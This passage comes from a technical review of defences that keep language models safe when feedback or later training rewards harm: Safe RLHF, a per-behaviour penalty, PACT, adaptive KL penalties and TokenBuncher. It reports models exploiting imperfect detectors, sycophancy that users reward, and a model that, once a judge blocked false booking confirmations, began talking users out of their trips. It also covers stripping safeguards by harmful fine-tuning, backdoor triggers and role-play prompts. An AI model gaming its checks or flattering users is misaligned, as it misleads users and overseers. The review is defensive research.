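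Safe RLHF protects against bad feedback only if the cost labels come from a better source than the reward labels. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, both sets of judgements covered the same pairs of answers. A developer could instead train the reward model on users' judgements of helpfulness and the cost model on trained reviewers' judgements of harm. A user who likes being encouraged to gamble could then raise the reward for answers that encourage it, but couldn't lower their cost.

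Even with an accurate cost model, Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. Suppose a model gives harmful answers with a cost of 5 to the 2% of users who reward them, and answers with a cost of −2 to everyone else. The average cost is −1.86, which is below zero, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the cost no longer offsets the reward for harm. Separate limits for different topics or groups of users would catch this if the developer knew which ones to separate. Safe RLHF suits a developer with bad feedback, but it can't protect a released model, because whoever trains it next can remove the cost term.

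### A penalty on one named behaviour

Shapira and colleagues derived a smaller correction, which aims only to stop one behaviour from becoming more common than it was in the reference model. Many policies would satisfy that condition. They chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, in order to keep as much as possible of what the reward teaches. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy. Ordinary RLHF reaches it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the behaviour:

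$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_u}{m_s}\right\}$$

As before, $m_u$ and $m_s$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's unsafe and safe answers. Training changes how often the unsafe behaviour occurs by an amount proportional to $m_u - m_s$. A penalty of $\lambda$ on unsafe answers divides $m_u$ by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, and $\lambda^{*}$ is the penalty that makes the two averages equal. If $m_u$ is already smaller than $m_s$, no penalty is needed. In the robbery example, $\lambda^{*}$ equals the reward gap of 1, and the plan's frequency stays at 1 in 10,000.

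The theorem controls how often harmful answers occur but not how severe they are. In an earlier example, every safe answer received a reward of 0.5, while 99% of unsafe answers received 0 and the other 1% received 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.04 keeps the share of unsafe answers constant. But the penalty is the same for every unsafe answer, so the high-reward ones still grow from 1% of unsafe answers to 99.6%. If the reward is highest for the most detailed plans, the model will give harmful answers no more often than before, but almost all of them will be detailed. Preventing this would require a detector that measures severity.

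A separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation. If a model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples would contain about one, which is too few to estimate $m_u$. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all relevant prompts, which keeps the behaviour from increasing on average, though it can still increase on individual prompts. For example, a model might agree with a false belief half the time on each of two prompts, with reward gaps of 2 and 0 in favour of agreement. If $\beta = 1$, a shared penalty of 1 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 73% on the first prompt and falls to 27% on the second.

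These limits work only if the developer can detect the behaviour in each rollout and knows which prompts the penalty applies to. For sycophancy, the developer must recognise when a user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model as the detector, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the policy's internal activations. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their judge blocked false booking confirmations and the model began talking users out of their trips.

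Shapira and colleagues proved the result but did not test the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several answers. The penalty can help only a developer who already knows which behaviour the feedback is encouraging. It does not protect against someone else training a released model.

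### Holding the model near its safe behaviour

A uniform KL penalty strong enough to keep harmful answers rare also limits useful learning. Two methods from 2026 try to constrain the model only where safety depends on it. Their tests used supervised fine-tuning on datasets containing harmful answers, so they show how well the methods keep a model from imitating those answers, but are weaker evidence of how well the methods would work if training rewarded harm.

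In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang and colleagues built a method called PACT around the 50 tokens they had linked to refusals. While the model learns its new task, PACT penalises it for departing from the reference model's probabilities for those tokens, with more weight on the tokens that matter most. PACT leaves the model largely free to change its probabilities for all other tokens.

An ordinary KL penalty on all tokens achieved little by itself. A model trained with this penalty to sort news articles by topic, on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, still gave unsafe answers to 73% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this to 69%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%.

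The largest improvement came from correcting the reference model's predictions. During fine-tuning, the reference model predicts each token from a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. That text makes the reference model less likely to refuse too, so staying close to its predictions gives little protection. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions that the reference model makes without the user's request, mainly near the start of the answer. This cut the share of unsafe answers to 10.5%. The final version, which relies less on those predictions later in the answer, gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time.

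The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on three tasks, again with a tenth of the data harmful.

| | Mathematics | Sentiment of film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before fine-tuning | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Unsafe answers, PACT | 29.5% | 20.5% | 13.5% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
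| Task accuracy, PACT | 80.9% | 92.8% | 89.1% |

PACT prevented most of the damage with a small loss of accuracy, but the model was still two to four times as likely to give unsafe answers as before fine-tuning. Results varied between models. After fine-tuning on mathematics with PACT, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers on HarmBench, while Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of requests, up from none.

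Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the KL penalty according to how risky the training data look. A critic gives each batch a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \beta_t\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

On data that look harmless, imitation has nine times the weight of the penalty, and on data that look very harmful the proportions reverse. The critic is either a simple classifier applied to the model's activations before the model writes anything, or a separate language model that rates the answers.

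Ordinary fine-tuning on purely harmful examples made five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters give unsafe answers to about 97% of requests. With the adaptive penalty, they gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 9%. Varying the penalty can't explain this result, because a fixed penalty worked almost exactly as well. Goel and colleagues tried a fixed weight of 0.9 on two of the models, which then gave unsafe answers 9.3% and 6.7% of the time. There is no reason to relax the penalty when all of the data are harmful.

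A better test of the adaptive penalty used mostly ordinary data, with harmful examples making up 1–9% of each dataset. The penalty kept the rate of unsafe answers between 1% and 9%, compared with 63–95% after ordinary fine-tuning. The models' scores for following harmless instructions never fell by more than 6 points. In four models, the method also cut harmful answers to prompts containing a hidden trigger from over 90% to between 4% and 18%. It worked less well when the data trained a model to take on a completely obedient persona, perhaps because the critic scores such examples as less harmful. In that case, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 16% of requests, compared with 23% without the defence.

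The version that reads activations took no more time than ordinary fine-tuning and, with some results stored in advance, used about a quarter more memory. The separate judge made training about 18% slower.

A developer could vary the KL penalty in RLHF in the same way, because the best policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the others. In theory, a $\beta$ of 0.22 on requests that the critic flags and 0.1 elsewhere would keep the robbery plan in the earlier example at 1% and still let a better answer to a harmless question rise from 1% to 99.6%. Neither study tested this, and it would fail on conversations that don't look dangerous, such as a lonely user asking for reassurance about gambling. Both methods suit developers with unreliable data and providers of fine-tuning services. They don't protect released weights, since anyone who trains the model can remove the penalty.

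### Leaving little to reinforce

Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher, a defence for models that other people will train. It changes the weights before release to make the model's answers to harmful requests as predictable as possible, so that on-policy training has almost no differences between answers to learn from.

The researchers first trained the model directly to have low entropy on a collection of harmful prompts, but this helped only slightly. After further training that rewarded harmful answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this defense still gave unsafe answers to 40.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 45% for the undefended version. The low entropy had not carried over to all the attacker's prompts, so the model still produced a few harmful rollouts, which were enough for the attacker's training to reinforce.

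The full method uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model samples several answers to each of about 10,000 harmful prompts and receives a higher reward when their entropy is lower. On 800 ordinary prompts, it receives a higher reward for staying close to its original behaviour. Because the model is trained on its own answers, the training also covers unusual ones that a fixed dataset might not include.

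The method works because the models already refused most harmful requests, so refusal was the easiest behaviour to make more certain. Low entropy by itself doesn't favour refusals, since a model that gave the same harmful answer every time would be just as predictable.

A second component, the Token Noiser, makes the defence harder to undo. At each step of a refusal, it trains the model to spread a small amount of probability randomly over all the tokens that would not continue the refusal. If later training pushes probability away from the refusal, much of it should go to random tokens, so the model produces nonsense instead of a usable harmful answer. The noise raises entropy slightly, which conflicts with the main goal, so Feng and colleagues alternate between the two kinds of training.

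Tests of the defence covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used four reinforcement learning algorithms to reward harm. Four earlier defences, designed against supervised fine-tuning, were tested for comparison. The table gives the range of results across all models and algorithms.

| After training on a reward for harm | No defence | Earlier defences | TokenBuncher |
|---|---|---|---|
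| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 43–57% | 27–65% | 0–1.3% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 68–86% | 46–86% | 0–1.9% |
| Correct answers on hazardous knowledge | 41–65% | 16–65% | 3–11% |

The models scored 3–11% on the questions about hazardous knowledge, well below random guessing, so they must have been refusing or writing nonsense. The test therefore doesn't show that they had lost the knowledge.

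The protection had little effect on ordinary use. Scores on two mathematics tests and one general knowledge test changed by less than 3 percentage points, and some rose. Creative writing scores barely changed. In a test for unnecessary refusals, the share of safe requests the models answered fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The models could still learn harmless tasks through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The protection remained after that training, and also after DPO on Bai and colleagues' preference data.

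Feng and colleagues tried to defeat the defence with more varied rollouts, longer training, and a reward for high entropy as well as harm. None of these raised the share of unsafe answers above about 3%. Unfamiliar prompts were more effective. The defence assumes that the developer's harmful prompts resemble the attacker's. When the attacker used requests set in invented scenarios or role-play, the defended 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to about 14% of requests in both tests. Adding a tenth of those prompts to the defence data brought the figure back below 1%. But a developer can do this only for kinds of prompt they have thought of, and cannot update a model after releasing its weights.

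Low entropy also can't stop training that supplies the harmful answer directly. When Feng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning before rewarding harm, the model became more harmful but also got worse at mathematics. Combining TokenBuncher with one of the earlier defences made this loss of ability much larger. They consider TokenBuncher a first attempt that better attacks may overcome.

TokenBuncher suits released models and fine-tuning services, whose providers can extend the defence as new kinds of prompt appear. It is less useful to a developer whose own feedback is bad. Feng and colleagues recommend applying it after RLHF, by which time the model has already learned from that feedback. Applying it earlier would not affect offline training on harmful answers in a dataset, and it would not cover conversations with gameable users unless the developer's collection of harmful prompts included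 similar ones. It would probably also make refusals harder to improve through on-policy training, for example to make them more helpful to someone in distress.

### Checks outside the optimiser

An independent safety reward, like the one Meta used alongside hearts, can correct errors in feedback if it comes from different people or a different method. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to use written rules or oversight by other models, which need not share annotators' biases. Those sources have their own blind spots, and user ratings can outweigh a safety reward whose weight is too low. Giving every answer flagged as unsafe the lowest possible reward would prevent user approval from outweighing the flag, but would not address harm the detector missed. Williams and colleagues found that mixing general safety examples into the training data helped little. The safety reward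 therefore has to cover the situations in which users reward harm.

An evaluation that can block a launch is useful because training does not optimise for it. Developers need to repeat tests on the finished model, because a test before training can miss rare harmful answers that a bad reward then reinforces. To find harm aimed at a minority, they could give the model the same request with different information about the user and compare the answers. OpenAI promised after April 2025 to let behaviour problems block a launch, but this helps only if its tests measure the relevant behaviour.

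A model intended for public release needs a different test, because its behaviour may change after release. Feng and colleagues point out that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to test how harmful its open-weight gpt-oss models could become. A developer can run such an experiment before publishing a model's weights, and withhold them if the result is too dangerous.

Rolling back to an earlier version works only while the developer controls the model that people use. OpenAI could replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it ran the service. Restoring the weights does not repair the feedback, so training on the same data again could reproduce the fault. The developer also has to restore a safe reference model. If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, one bad round can introduce harmful behaviour into the reference, and the KL penalty will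 then penalise changes that remove it.
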